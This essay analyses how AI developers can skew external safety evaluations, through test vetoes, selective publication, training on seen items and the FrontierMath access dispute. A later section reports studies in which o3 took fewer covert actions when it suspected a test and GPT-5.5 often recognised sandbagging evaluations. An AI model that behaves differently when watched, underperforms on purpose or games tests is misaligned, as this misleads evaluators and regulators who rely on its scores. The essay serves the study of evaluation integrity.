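Unravelling concerns information that a developer already has and might withhold. A developer can also gain from controlling the design of a test, even when it knows no more than anyone else and reports every result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how this kind of control helps, using the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right.

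A prosecutor and a judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without an investigation she acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%. The prosecutor can choose which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must report whatever they turn up. The investigation that wins him the most convictions implicates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 of the innocent ones.

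Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's investigation implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An implicated defendant therefore has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that only 30% are guilty. She also knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it, but she is still right to follow its results given the information she has.

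The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Without it, she could acquit everyone and be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With it, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones it clears, for a total of 70 again.

Suppose a regulator allows a system's release only if the risk is 10% or less, and the developer doesn't yet know whether its own system is safe. A perfect test would clear it with probability 80%. The developer's ideal test clears every safe system and as many unsafe ones as the regulator will tolerate. Out of 1,000 such systems, it would clear 800 safe ones and 89 unsafe ones, since 89 is 10% of 889. This test catches only 56% of unsafe systems and raises the chance of release to 89%. The developer therefore wants a test just good enough to convince the regulator, and a veto over individual items is a convenient way to get one. The weak test from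 the earlier example would not work, because the regulator would put the risk after a clean result at 17% and block the release.

These results rest on several assumptions that may fail for AI evaluation. The most important is that the judge sees which investigation the prosecutor chose. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if she knows this and can verify whatever he tells her, letting him conceal the outcome changes nothing, because she will read silence as bad news. They give drug trials as a real example, since leading medical journals require trials to be registered before enrolling anyone, which lets outsiders see the choice. By contrast, readers of an AI evaluation often learn only about the test that ran.

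If readers don't know how the test was chosen, the developer can gain more than the theory allows. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that their prosecutor could not gain more under other rules of communication, but this limit applies only if the judge understands the rules. If she wrongly believed that the investigation never implicated the innocent, he could use one that implicated everybody and win every case. Kamenica (2019) states in a later review that the theory is about decision-makers who understand how the information came about.

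The prosecutor and the judge also start from the same beliefs, but a developer and its readers may not. A developer has usually run its own tests, so its choice of an outside test reveals some of what it knows, as the veto did in the earlier example. It may also misjudge what readers already believe. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants, so the guilt rate could be as low as 20%. If the true rate were 25% and the prosecutor used the investigation designed for 30%, a defendant it implicated would be guilty with probability 44%, and the judge would acquit everyone. A developer that is unsure what its readers believe therefore has some reason to accept a more rigorous test than it would like.

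The prosecutor's investigation also has no investigator who can make their own choices, whereas an outside evaluator may resist the developer or give in. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a similar situation, in which a central bank's report follows an official method with some probability and otherwise contains whatever the country's leader wants. The firm that reads the report can't tell which happened. Readers of AI evaluations are in the firm's position when they know that developers sometimes influence evaluators but not whether it happened this time.

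### Picking the best of several results

A developer can get much the same effect as a veto by allowing every test and then choosing which result to publish. In both cases, readers see a result that someone selected based on its likely or actual value.

Take ten attempts at the same test by equally good versions of a model, with scores that vary only by chance and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The best of the ten stays below a given level only if all ten do. Each attempt has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and 0.933 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.5. So half the time the best score is more than 1.5 standard deviations too high. The expected best is slightly higher than that, because now and then one attempt is very lucky:

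∫ 10 *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)⁹ d*x* ≈ 1.54

Here φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ(*x*) is the chance that one attempt scores below *x*. If the model's true success rate is 40% and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, a developer that publishes its best result will report about 48% on average. On a dangerous-capability test, it would publish its lowest result and report about 32%. Each further attempt raises the expected best result by less. The expected best is 1.87 standard deviations above the average for twenty attempts and 2.25 for fifty.

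A reader who knows there were ten attempts can correct for this. In a second version of Milgrom's sales model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's observations, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer knows how many observations there were and assumes that the unreported ones are no better than the worst one reported. A reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can't make that inference.

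The best-known dispute about this in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site scores each model from these votes using the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates strength from wins and losses while allowing for the strength of the opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested many unreleased variants under anonymous names and published a score only for the one they released.

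Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images, making 43. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues saw none from academic laboratories. (The abstract of the later NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.)

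Researchers tested what a company could gain by submitting more than one entry. They entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, as the leaderboard's operator is now called, replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error and so gave no evidence of a real difference. That is true, but it doesn't answer the argument, because a company that can choose the higher of two scores gains from chance even when the models are identical. If the margins of about 20 points are 95% intervals, as is usual, one standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of ten identical copies would at first score about 16 points too high.

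The leaderboard's operator, Arena, has a better case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' spring 2025 paper gives two figures for the simulated gain in different places, about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from twenty. By the arithmetic above, a gain of 100 from ten needs variants whose scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from twenty needs only about 27. Arena objects that the researchers picked the spread arbitrarily, and that choice did determine the size of the simulated gain. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new users vote. Neither side is neutral, since the lead researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena works closely with the companies it ranks.

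Singh and colleagues also disagree with Arena about whether private testing is fair. They describe it as an unstated privilege of a few favoured companies. Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024, that any provider may submit as many variants as it has capacity to handle, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself in early 2025. That count includes image models, and Singh and colleagues say Cohere's private entries were part of their experiment.

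The operator has since changed some of its practices. In its detailed reply to the paper, it promised that if more than ten variants had been in private testing at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. In September, LMArena (2025), as the company was then called, published a policy that covers every model tested privately before release, however many variants were tested, but asks only for "enough" fresh votes. In the policy, the company also states openly that all providers may test several variants, and promises a public list of retired models.

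New votes shrink an excess that is due to luck. If a score is 16 points too high by luck and an equal number of new votes comes in, the excess falls to about 8 points, and it keeps falling as more votes arrive. The equivalent for a safety test would be to run new items on the version the developer chose.

But fresh votes don't show how many variants the company tried. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score, prevent companies from withdrawing any, and cap the number of private variants, suggesting a limit of three at a time. Under the September policy, LMArena still sends the results for unreleased models privately to the provider, which can withdraw a model during testing. LMArena had first responded publicly that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this doesn't address the issue, because the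 company has picked that model from dozens and the others' scores stay unpublished.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Arena argues that private testing benefits everyone by helping companies find their best model. If a company releases the strongest of 27 variants and new voters confirm its score, that score is accurate for people using the model. But it isn't an accurate way to compare how good two companies are at building models, because one may have had 27 chances and the other only one. Unpublished results matter even more in dangerous-capability tests, because a variant that scored badly may be almost the same model as the one on sale.

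### Tests that nobody proposes

A veto can distort the evidence even if the developer never uses it. An evaluator may need two months to build a sensitive test but only two weeks to build a weak one. If it builds the sensitive test and the developer refuses, it may have nothing to run before the launch. It may also worry that it will lose access to the next model if it makes a difficult request. It can avoid both problems by proposing only the weak test.

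Suppose the evaluators in the worked example can guess which developers would refuse the sensitive test, and propose the weak test to those developers and the sensitive test to the rest. The same systems take the same tests as before, so the risk after a clean result is still 12.8% overall and 39% for systems that passed the weak test. But the evaluators can now truthfully report in every case that the developer vetoed nothing. A reader who takes this to mean that the sensitive test went ahead will put the risk at 2.6%.

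In practice, evaluators won't guess this well. If they propose the weak test to everyone to avoid vetoes, they remove the selection effect but also lose most of the information. They catch 40 of the 200 unsafe systems instead of 160, and a clean result lowers the chance that a system is unsafe only to 17%.

If an evaluator doesn't propose a sensitive test because it expects a veto, it won't find out whether the developer would have agreed. The evaluator could be wrong for years, and the developer would have no reason to correct it because it would see no requests for the test.

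This argument comes from the model and from ordinary incentives. It is hard to test because an unproposed test seldom leaves a record, although METR and Redwood have described some of their own drafting choices. In the laboratory study by Jin and colleagues, how much players withheld depended strongly on what they expected the receivers to do, and on average their expectations were right. That game involved disclosing information, not proposing tests, so it supports the mechanism only by analogy. Evaluators also drop tests for good reasons, such as cost, danger or a better idea, so a dropped test may have nothing to do with the developer's veto.

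### When a veto does little harm

A veto does little harm if refusals are unrelated to the likely result. A company might, for instance, have banned outside access to its model weights years before it built the system. In the example, if developers of safe and unsafe systems all refused 28% of the time, which keeps the total number of refusals the same, readers could learn nothing about safety from a refusal. They could then interpret each test without adjusting for the veto, with a risk of 5% after a clean sensitive test and 17% after a clean weak one, but they would still need to know which test ran. If reports concealed this, the risk after a clean result would be 8.8%, and readers would still believe it was 5%.

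Full disclosure prevents that mistake. It also works when refusals do depend on the likely result, as long as readers draw the right conclusion from them. A cautious buyer could reject every system whose developer used the veto. It would then accept the 624 systems that passed the sensitive test, of which 16 are unsafe. If developers had no veto, it would accept 800 systems, of which 40 are unsafe. So the buyer accepts fewer unsafe systems when developers have a veto, but it also rejects 152 safe ones that passed the weak test.

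Disclosing refusals can't replace the missing results, though. With the veto in use, evaluators catch 88 unsafe systems instead of 160, and a regulator can't use a list of refusals to find out what is wrong with the other 72.

If a vetoed test were replaced by one that also flagged 80% of unsafe systems, the risk that a system with a clean result is unsafe would still be 5%, even if the veto were hidden. But the replacement has to be as good at finding the faults of this particular system, not just as good on average. Suppose each of two tests misses 20% of unsafe systems, independently of the other. A developer that has privately tried both can veto the one its system fails. An unsafe system then has a 36% chance of escaping detection, because it only has to pass one of the two tests. If every developer did this, the risk after a clean result would be about 8%.

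The evaluator should therefore choose the substitute, and should pick one that tests the same ability as the original. In the forty-item intrusion test, it could replace a live network with a sealed copy that requires the same steps, and would probably lose little information. If it replaced the ten items on moving between machines with ten harder ones on stealing passwords, the test would still have forty items, but the evaluator would learn nothing about moving between machines, the step the developer had refused to let it test.

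## What happens when the developer sees the questions in advance

A developer that refuses nothing can still change a test's result if it reads the items in advance. Suppose the group in the intrusion example sends all forty items to the developer a month before the test, and the developer approves every one. The group's report will describe exactly the test it planned. But the forty items are a sample of the problems an intruder might face, and a month may be long enough for the developer to change the model's performance on those items without changing its performance on the rest.

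The developer could train the model on the test questions or on similar tasks, adjust the system's safeguards or settings while the test runs, or choose which version of the model to submit.

### Four ways to change the score

A model that has trained on an item may reproduce a memorized answer, which researchers call contamination. This can happen by accident, for example if an engineer saves the items in a shared folder that a colleague later adds to the training data. To detect it, the evaluator can hold back some items and compare the model's scores on those with its scores on the items the developer saw. The evaluator can also check, as OpenAI advises, whether the model reproduces details of a task before solving it. If the model types a password that appears only in item 17 before it has opened any files, it was probably trained on item 17. A developer that wants a low score could instead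 train the model to fail the items. The model would then not output a memorized password, but it would still do better on the held-back items.

Training on similar tasks is harder to condemn and harder to detect. After reading the ten items on moving between machines, the developer might write a thousand practice tasks of the same kind. Improving a model's skills is ordinary work, and if the model gets better at moving through networks, the higher score is accurate. But the score is misleading if the model has learned only the habits of the item writers, who might, for example, always leave the password in a configuration file. Held-back items by the same writers won't reveal this, because they reflect the same habits. The evaluator needs tasks that require the same ability but that other people have built differently.

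Knowing the scoring method may be enough for a developer to game an evaluation. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of a classifier that an evaluator will judge by its true positive rate, the share of real cases it catches. The developer could raise this rate at the expense of other measures, for instance by making the classifier flag nearly everything.

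A developer could also tighten a filter against the forty requests during the test and loosen it afterwards. That would be hard to do innocently, but an ordinary update can have the same effect, such as a switch to a cheaper filter the week after the test. The evaluator can detect either change by repeating part of the test after release, using customer accounts that the developer can't identify. If the tighter filter stays in place, the system is safer, at least against those forty requests.

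Finally, a developer that has the items can run them on every candidate model and submit the one with the most convenient score. If it then sells that version, it may have acted in good faith, but the score will be partly luck because it was picked from several. If it sells a different version, the report describes a product that nobody can buy. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let people check that the tested and released versions match without learning anything else about the model. Someone would still have to check that the developer attached each identifier to the right model. Bucknall and colleagues hope that cryptography will eventually be able to prove this.

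### Volkswagen and the cost of faking

Volkswagen made some of its cars behave differently during emissions tests. In the United States, manufacturers run most of these tests at their own facilities, using a public procedure, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) audits the data and retests some vehicles. According to the EPA's 2015 notice of violation, which Bucknall and colleagues quote, some Volkswagen models contained software that detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These inputs closely tracked the federal test procedure. The cars met the limits in the laboratory, but their emission controls worked less effectively on the road.

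Bucknall and colleagues think Volkswagen probably couldn't have written such precise software without knowing the test in such detail. A public procedure is still useful because manufacturers need to know what they must achieve. A regulator can keep the procedure public and also measure some cars on ordinary roads, where the software would turn the emissions controls down.

An AI developer wouldn't need software like Volkswagen's to detect a test. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the developer usually knows when each test takes place and still controls the system, whereas Volkswagen's cars were in other people's possession.

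*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) presents a mathematical model of tests that the tested party can fake, with emissions testing as the main example. The manufacturer knows how the test works and can secretly alter what it measures, at a cost that rises with the size of the alteration. The regulator wants to approve only products that meet a standard, and designs the test knowing that the manufacturer may cheat. The best test has a pass mark stricter than the real standard, and manufacturers whose products meet the real standard cheat to reach the pass mark.

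Suppose a regulator wants to approve AI systems with a true safety score of at least 50 out of 100. Each point a developer fakes costs it one-twentieth of what approval is worth, so it will fake at most 20 points. If the pass mark is 50, systems with true scores as low as 30 will pass. If the regulator raises the pass mark to 70, a developer whose system has a true score of 50 can fake the 20 points it needs, but one whose system has a true score of 49 would have to fake 21, which costs more than approval is worth. The regulator then approves every system with a true score of at least 50 and no others.

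Raising the pass mark stops working if faking is cheaper. If each faked point cost one-eightieth of what approval is worth, a developer could afford to fake 80 points, and the pass mark would have to be 130 on a scale that ends at 100. If true scores are spread evenly over the scale, the regulator's best test guarantees approval only at 100 and gives lower scores a smaller chance. For example, a system that honestly scores 40 is approved a quarter of the time. Its developer could guarantee approval by faking a score of 100, but the extra 60 points would cost three-quarters of what approval is worth, which cancels out the gain. The regulator knowingly approves some unsafe systems so that their developers have no reason to cheat.

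If faking a result takes no effort or money, the test is useless because every developer can get whatever result it wants. The regulator can then do no better than approve all the systems or reject them all, based on what it believed beforehand.

Perez-Richet and Skreta treat the difficulty of faking a result as fixed, but in an AI test much of it depends on what the developer has seen. Raising a model's score on unknown intrusion tasks may take months of real improvement, while raising it on forty known ones might take an afternoon. Showing the developer the tasks therefore brings the test closer to being useless. Hiding them makes faking harder and is fairer than setting a stricter pass mark. Under the stricter mark in the first example, an honest developer whose model has a true score of 60 would fail unless it faked ten points.

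In their model, another remedy is to detect the faking and discount the result accordingly. If faking is free, no test can be informative without this. This remedy requires a more detailed result than pass or fail, so that readers can mark down a high score in proportion to the faking. An evaluator could let readers do this roughly by publishing separate scores for the items the developer saw and the items it didn't.

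### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath in November 2024, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems written by mathematicians to test AI systems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25% of the problems. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support, which earlier versions hadn't mentioned.

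A January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians involved hadn't known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to email about the problems, to prevent leaks. The post also reported, second-hand, that OpenAI had the problems and answers.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the questions in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. He called the lack of transparency a mistake, and wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing who funded the benchmark or who could see it. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and Besiroglu described a separate set of questions that OpenAI hadn't seen. But Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at around the same time that this set was still in development.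 Glazer believed OpenAI's score, but The Decoder quoted him as saying that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the new set.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* clarified the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50 held-out problems, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so rival developers had no equal right to see them. Epoch AI had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It requested that permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI added that it had always been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring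 the work. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch AI had told only some of them, without naming the company.

Nobody has publicly shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and OpenAI denied using them to guide the development of o1 or o3. Several people who replied to the LessWrong post worried that a company could run the problems on many small experimental models and keep whatever changes raised the score. This wouldn't break a promise not to train on the problems, but it would still fit the models to the benchmark.

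Later results give some evidence about whether access helped. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems in the hardest tier that OpenAI could see (18%) and 10 of the 20 that it couldn't (50%). Epoch AI found "no evidence of over-fitting". According to its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the hardest-tier problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 52% of those 237 problems and 42% of the other 53. Epoch AI found neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences statistically significant.

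These results count against a large benefit from access but can't rule out a moderate one. With groups of 237 and 53 problems, a 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from −5 to 25 points. OpenAI also had the statements of the 53 held-out problems in the easier tiers and could have worked out solutions itself.

In the hardest tier, the held-out problems may be easier than the others, which could hide any benefit OpenAI got from seeing the others. Epoch AI could check by comparing GPT-5.2 Pro's results with those of a rival's model, whose developer has seen neither group. GPT-5.2 Pro did 32 points better on the held-out problems. If the rival's model does too, those problems are probably easier and access probably made no difference. If the rival's model does 50 points better on them, access may have raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score on the problems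 OpenAI had seen by about 18 points.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the FrontierMath benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It contains 338 problems, twelve of them public. The benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, now discloses OpenAI's funding and access and links to a conflict of interest statement.

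Epoch AI arranged a newer set, Open Problems, differently. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI is the sole owner of this set of problems that mathematicians haven't yet solved. It sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions, and as of July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer. In *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI commits to granting access uniformly and to nobody exclusively. A developer with a verifier can test as many solutions as it likes, but this does less damage than access to an ordinary answer key, because there is no known answer for the model to memorise and a correct attempt still solves the problem.

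### When the model recognises a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, and may then behave differently during them.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often OpenAI's o3 took covert actions. Removing speculation about being in a test from its reasoning raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such speculation into other samples lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. So o3 took fewer covert actions when its reasoning included the idea that it was being tested, and a test it could identify would make it look safer than it was.

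The results for GPT-5.5 are less clear. OpenAI reports that the model scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task in Apollo's test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), so there was little sign that it was holding back. But it showed signs of recognising that it was being evaluated in 52% of samples from the same test, compared with 0% of the comparison samples.

The gap suggests that something about the sandbagging scenario revealed that it was a test. It shows that a model can often recognise a test, so keeping the items secret from the developer isn't enough to prevent recognition. It doesn't show that sharing a design with the developer makes recognition more likely, because OpenAI reports no comparison between designs it had seen and designs it hadn't. It also doesn't show that the model faked half of its answers.

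Developer review could still make a model more likely to recognise that it is being tested. If a developer copies a test's format into thousands of practice tasks, the model may learn what tests look like as well as how to solve them. It might then recognise even a new item as a test, although nobody at the company decided to cheat.

Recognition is also hard to measure from outside. Researchers can search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the model may recognize a test without writing that down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which found written signs of awareness at a rate of 0.8% and unwritten signs, detected from the model's internal activity, at 6.5%. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access to this internal activity and to versions of models in which the developer has suppressed the awareness. Apollo is an evaluator and would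 benefit from that access, but the o3 experiment supports its case, since researchers had to edit the model's reasoning to run it. Evaluators would then depend even more on the developer, because they would need its help to find out whether their own tests worked.

### What a reviewer needs to know

The developer can do much of a useful review without seeing the items that count. In the intrusion test, the group could disclose the following:

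| What the group discloses | What the developer can check | How the developer could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic: the four steps of an intrusion | Whether the test fits a realistic threat | Train the model on the same steps |
| Hazards: every domain name and address in the test network, and how the group has sealed it | Whether a "fictional" target is real, and whether the model could get out | Use the addresses to recognise the test |
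| Tools: the software the model can use | Whether a tool is faulty, or dangerous in the hands of this model | Practise with the same tools |
| Format: the length of tasks, the number of images and the form of answers | Whether its service will cut off or reject anything | Teach the model to recognise the format |
| Two or three sample items that don't count towards the score | Whether the instructions are clear and the tasks are solvable | Write similar practice tasks |

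A reviewer could have caught some of the mistakes in earlier tests without seeing the questions. A list of domain names would have been enough to spot the real company in Irregular's test. The limits on images and answer length that spoiled some of the first runs in *IB2* were matters of format.

The developer couldn't use this information to find a missing file in item 23. The group could instead ask an independent expert to try all forty items, or show the developer the items after the model has run but before publishing the score. The developer could then object to faulty items but could no longer affect the model's answers. However, the group couldn't treat those items as secret in later tests.

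Developers can reasonably argue that they could help evaluators more if they knew more about the evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who realised, after reading an audit report by the group now called METR, that they could have helped the group find concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that the developer could often provide the same benefit by giving the evaluator more access to the model or more information about it. They think the evaluator's independence may justify the time it might waste rediscovering what the developer already knows.

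### Held-out, fresh and blind tests

Held-out items, which the developer hasn't seen and can't train on, are the simplest protection. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record each item when the evaluator uses it. Some companies offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to keep the data those customers send, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt whether an evaluator could verify it. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, tested o3 on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private one away from OpenAI's servers. An evaluator that can't run the model elsewhere should treat a held-out item as secret only until its first use.

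Fresh test items avoid contamination for a while because they didn't exist when the model was trained. OpenAI worried that GPT-6 Astra might have seen well-known software vulnerabilities, so it built a test from vulnerabilities dated June to August 2026. This deals with accidental contamination, but a developer that writes its own fresh test still sees every item.

Epoch AI has taken a similar approach with 68 mathematics problems that had no known solution as of August 2026. It expects solutions to reach training data eventually, and plans to compare later models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended. The set will therefore shrink as people and models solve more of the problems.

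Earlier work may also make a new problem easier than its author realizes. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

With blind test data, an independent body holds the test items and runs the tests for everyone. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started such a programme in July 2026. Researchers can contribute datasets and tasks, and NIST will test leading models on them. Developers can submit models and learn how those models did against competitors' without getting the data. The programme begins with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety video.

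NIST warns that success on its few early datasets may not predict performance in other uses. The programme is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part. Repeated testing could also leak information about secret data, because a developer that submits twenty versions and gets detailed scores for each will learn which changes help on the hidden items. Limiting submissions would reduce this leakage.

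### Keeping secrets on both sides

The evaluator wants to hide its items from the developer, while the developer wants to hide its model's weights from the evaluator. Each may also need to know something that the other is hiding. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it using sets. Let *P* stand for the information a party wants to keep private and *R* for the information it requires from the other, with *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. The problem exists when

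*P*ᴹ ∩ *R*ᴱ ≠ ∅ and *P*ᴱ ∩ *R*ᴹ ≠ ∅

or, in words, when each side requires at least one thing that the other wants to keep private. The developer may have no need to read the items themselves, but it does need assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits. If it gets this by watching the test, it will see the items anyway. A monitor that stops a dangerous run, as Anthropic now requires for some tests, creates the same difficulty if the developer operates it.

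A trusted intermediary could see both the model and the questions, run the test, and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, and the intermediary could also operate the safety monitor. But developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to agree on someone competent and unbiased to hold the evaluator's unpublished tests and the model, which is the developer's most valuable asset.

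Cryptography might reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to show that a score came from a particular model while keeping the weights secret. But the two proposals of this kind that Bucknall and colleagues examined assume that the developer can see the whole audit, so they protect only the developer. An earlier proposal for a system to let outsiders run many kinds of audit on a private model required the developer to read and approve all the audit code. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that could prove to an evaluator that a developer wasn't recording the evaluator's prompts.

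Secure enclaves come closer to protecting both sides. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip that can run a program on data without letting the machine's owner read the data. The developer could put in the weights and the evaluator could put in the items, and only the scores would come out. Trask and colleagues demonstrated a version of this in 2024, but it could run only benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. An intrusion test would be much harder to run in an enclave, because the model has to use tools on a network of simulated machines for hours.

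Even a perfect enclave would protect only the test questions. A developer that knew the topic could still train the model on similar tasks, and the model might still recognise the test.

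## Whose permission research ethics requires

Researchers usually need permission to study people, and a developer might argue that researchers should also need permission to study its model. Whether that follows depends on who gives the permission and what it protects. Patients can refuse to join a drug trial because the drug might injure them. A company has a much weaker claim to refuse an evaluation because the findings might embarrass it.

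Canada's three federal research funding agencies require the institutions they fund to follow the Tri-Council Policy Statement, their joint policy on research involving humans. The current edition is the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 (2022)*.

### What advance approval is for

Under TCPS 2, a study of people normally needs both the participants' consent and approval from a research ethics board.

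Consent rests on respect for persons, the principle that people should decide for themselves whether to take part, knowing the risks. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the researchers to withdraw their data. A research ethics board exists to protect participants' welfare. The Panel on Research Ethics requires institutions to keep boards free of inappropriate influence, including conflicts of interest. A researcher who can't settle a disagreement with a board can appeal.

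Some AI evaluations involve people. Suppose the group in the intrusion example recruited sixty volunteers to attempt the break-in with the model's help. The group would have to tell them what it was recording and who would see it, and an ethics board should review the plan. If the group tests only the model on a simulated network, the test has no participants to protect. It could still harm outsiders, as the accidents of 2026 did, which is a reason for safety rules.

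Even participants don't get to approve a study's design. In a blinded drug trial, they know the odds of getting each treatment but not which one they will get. The Panel on Research Ethics also lets boards approve some studies that withhold the true purpose or skip prior consent. Its example is a study of whether people return a wallet dropped in the street, which wouldn't work if the researchers warned them first. Such a study must carry no more than minimal risk, be unlikely to harm the participants' welfare, and be impossible or impracticable to do properly with prior consent. In other studies, participants can refuse to take part, but they have no say in the design, including the scoring.

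### Which role a developer fills

If a developer were treated as a participant because it cooperates voluntarily and has something to lose, it could withdraw after a bad result and ask for the data back. The right to withdraw protects a person's body and private life, but it would give a company a veto over unfavourable findings. An executive who agrees to an interview becomes a participant and can refuse to answer questions, but that gives the company no power over the rest of the study.

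The role of host institution fits a developer better. The University of Waterloo's *Guidelines for conducting research within structures and gatekeepers* defines a gatekeeper as someone who controls access to a structure, such as a school principal or the director of an organisation. A developer similarly controls access to its model. Waterloo treats the gatekeeper's permission as separate from an ethics board's approval, which has a different purpose. A principal may turn researchers away because they would disrupt lessons or upset the pupils. But the principal has a conflict of interest if the researchers are studying whether the school is badly run. Letting researchers in also doesn't entitle the principal to mark the researchers' tests.

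The developer is often also the evaluation's sponsor. An organisation that pays for a study of its own work, for its own use, can reasonably ask whatever questions it likes. The Panel on Research Ethics exempts an organisation's ordinary evaluation of its own programmes from ethics board review, although later use of the data for research may require review. An AI developer has the same freedom when it hires testers to help it improve a model. This becomes a problem when the developer presents the result to outsiders as independent evidence. *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) cites reviews of drug, tobacco and food research in which industry-funded studies tended to favour the funder.

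The two remaining roles, community and partner, have a real tradition of shared control over research design. This section first covers a rule written for organisations that don't want to be studied.

### Research that an institution does not welcome

Article 3.6 of TCPS 2 covers what the Panel on Research Ethics calls critical inquiry, the analysis of social structures, public policies and other social phenomena. For such research, "permission is not required from an institution, organization or other group" being studied. The panel names several possible subjects, including corporations, governments and interest groups.

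The panel argues that if researchers needed an institution's approval, they would be unlikely to effectively study institutional sexual abuse or a government's silencing of dissident scientists, and the public would lose important knowledge. The institutions with the most to hide would refuse most often, which is the same selection effect as in the worked example of 1,000 AI systems.

The panel also says an ethics board shouldn't prohibit a study because an organisation dislikes it or because a government hasn't approved it. Boards normally weigh a study's risks against its benefits, but the panel says they shouldn't use this analysis to block critical research on powerful institutions and people. Such research may legitimately oppose the interests of the people in charge and may even do them some harm.

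The argument behind Article 3.6 applies across disciplines because it rests on what happens to the evidence when the subject can refuse. A developer has at least as much reason to refuse an unwelcome test as a ministry has to refuse an unwelcome historian. A developer could object that an intrusion test is closer to product testing than to a critique of a corporation's policies. The wording gives that objection some support, since the article governs research involving humans and the panel explains it in terms of the social sciences and humanities. The article also doesn't bind or protect a private evaluator in London or San Francisco.

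A more serious limit is that Article 3.6 doesn't guarantee researchers access to the organisations they study. The panel acknowledges that organisations may have their own requirements for access to their sites and people. A researcher studying abuse in a church can interview former members and read court records without the church's help, but an evaluator testing an unreleased model can get access only through the developer. So although the article supports the view that an evaluator shouldn't need a developer's approval, it doesn't stop the developer from vetoing a study indirectly by refusing access.

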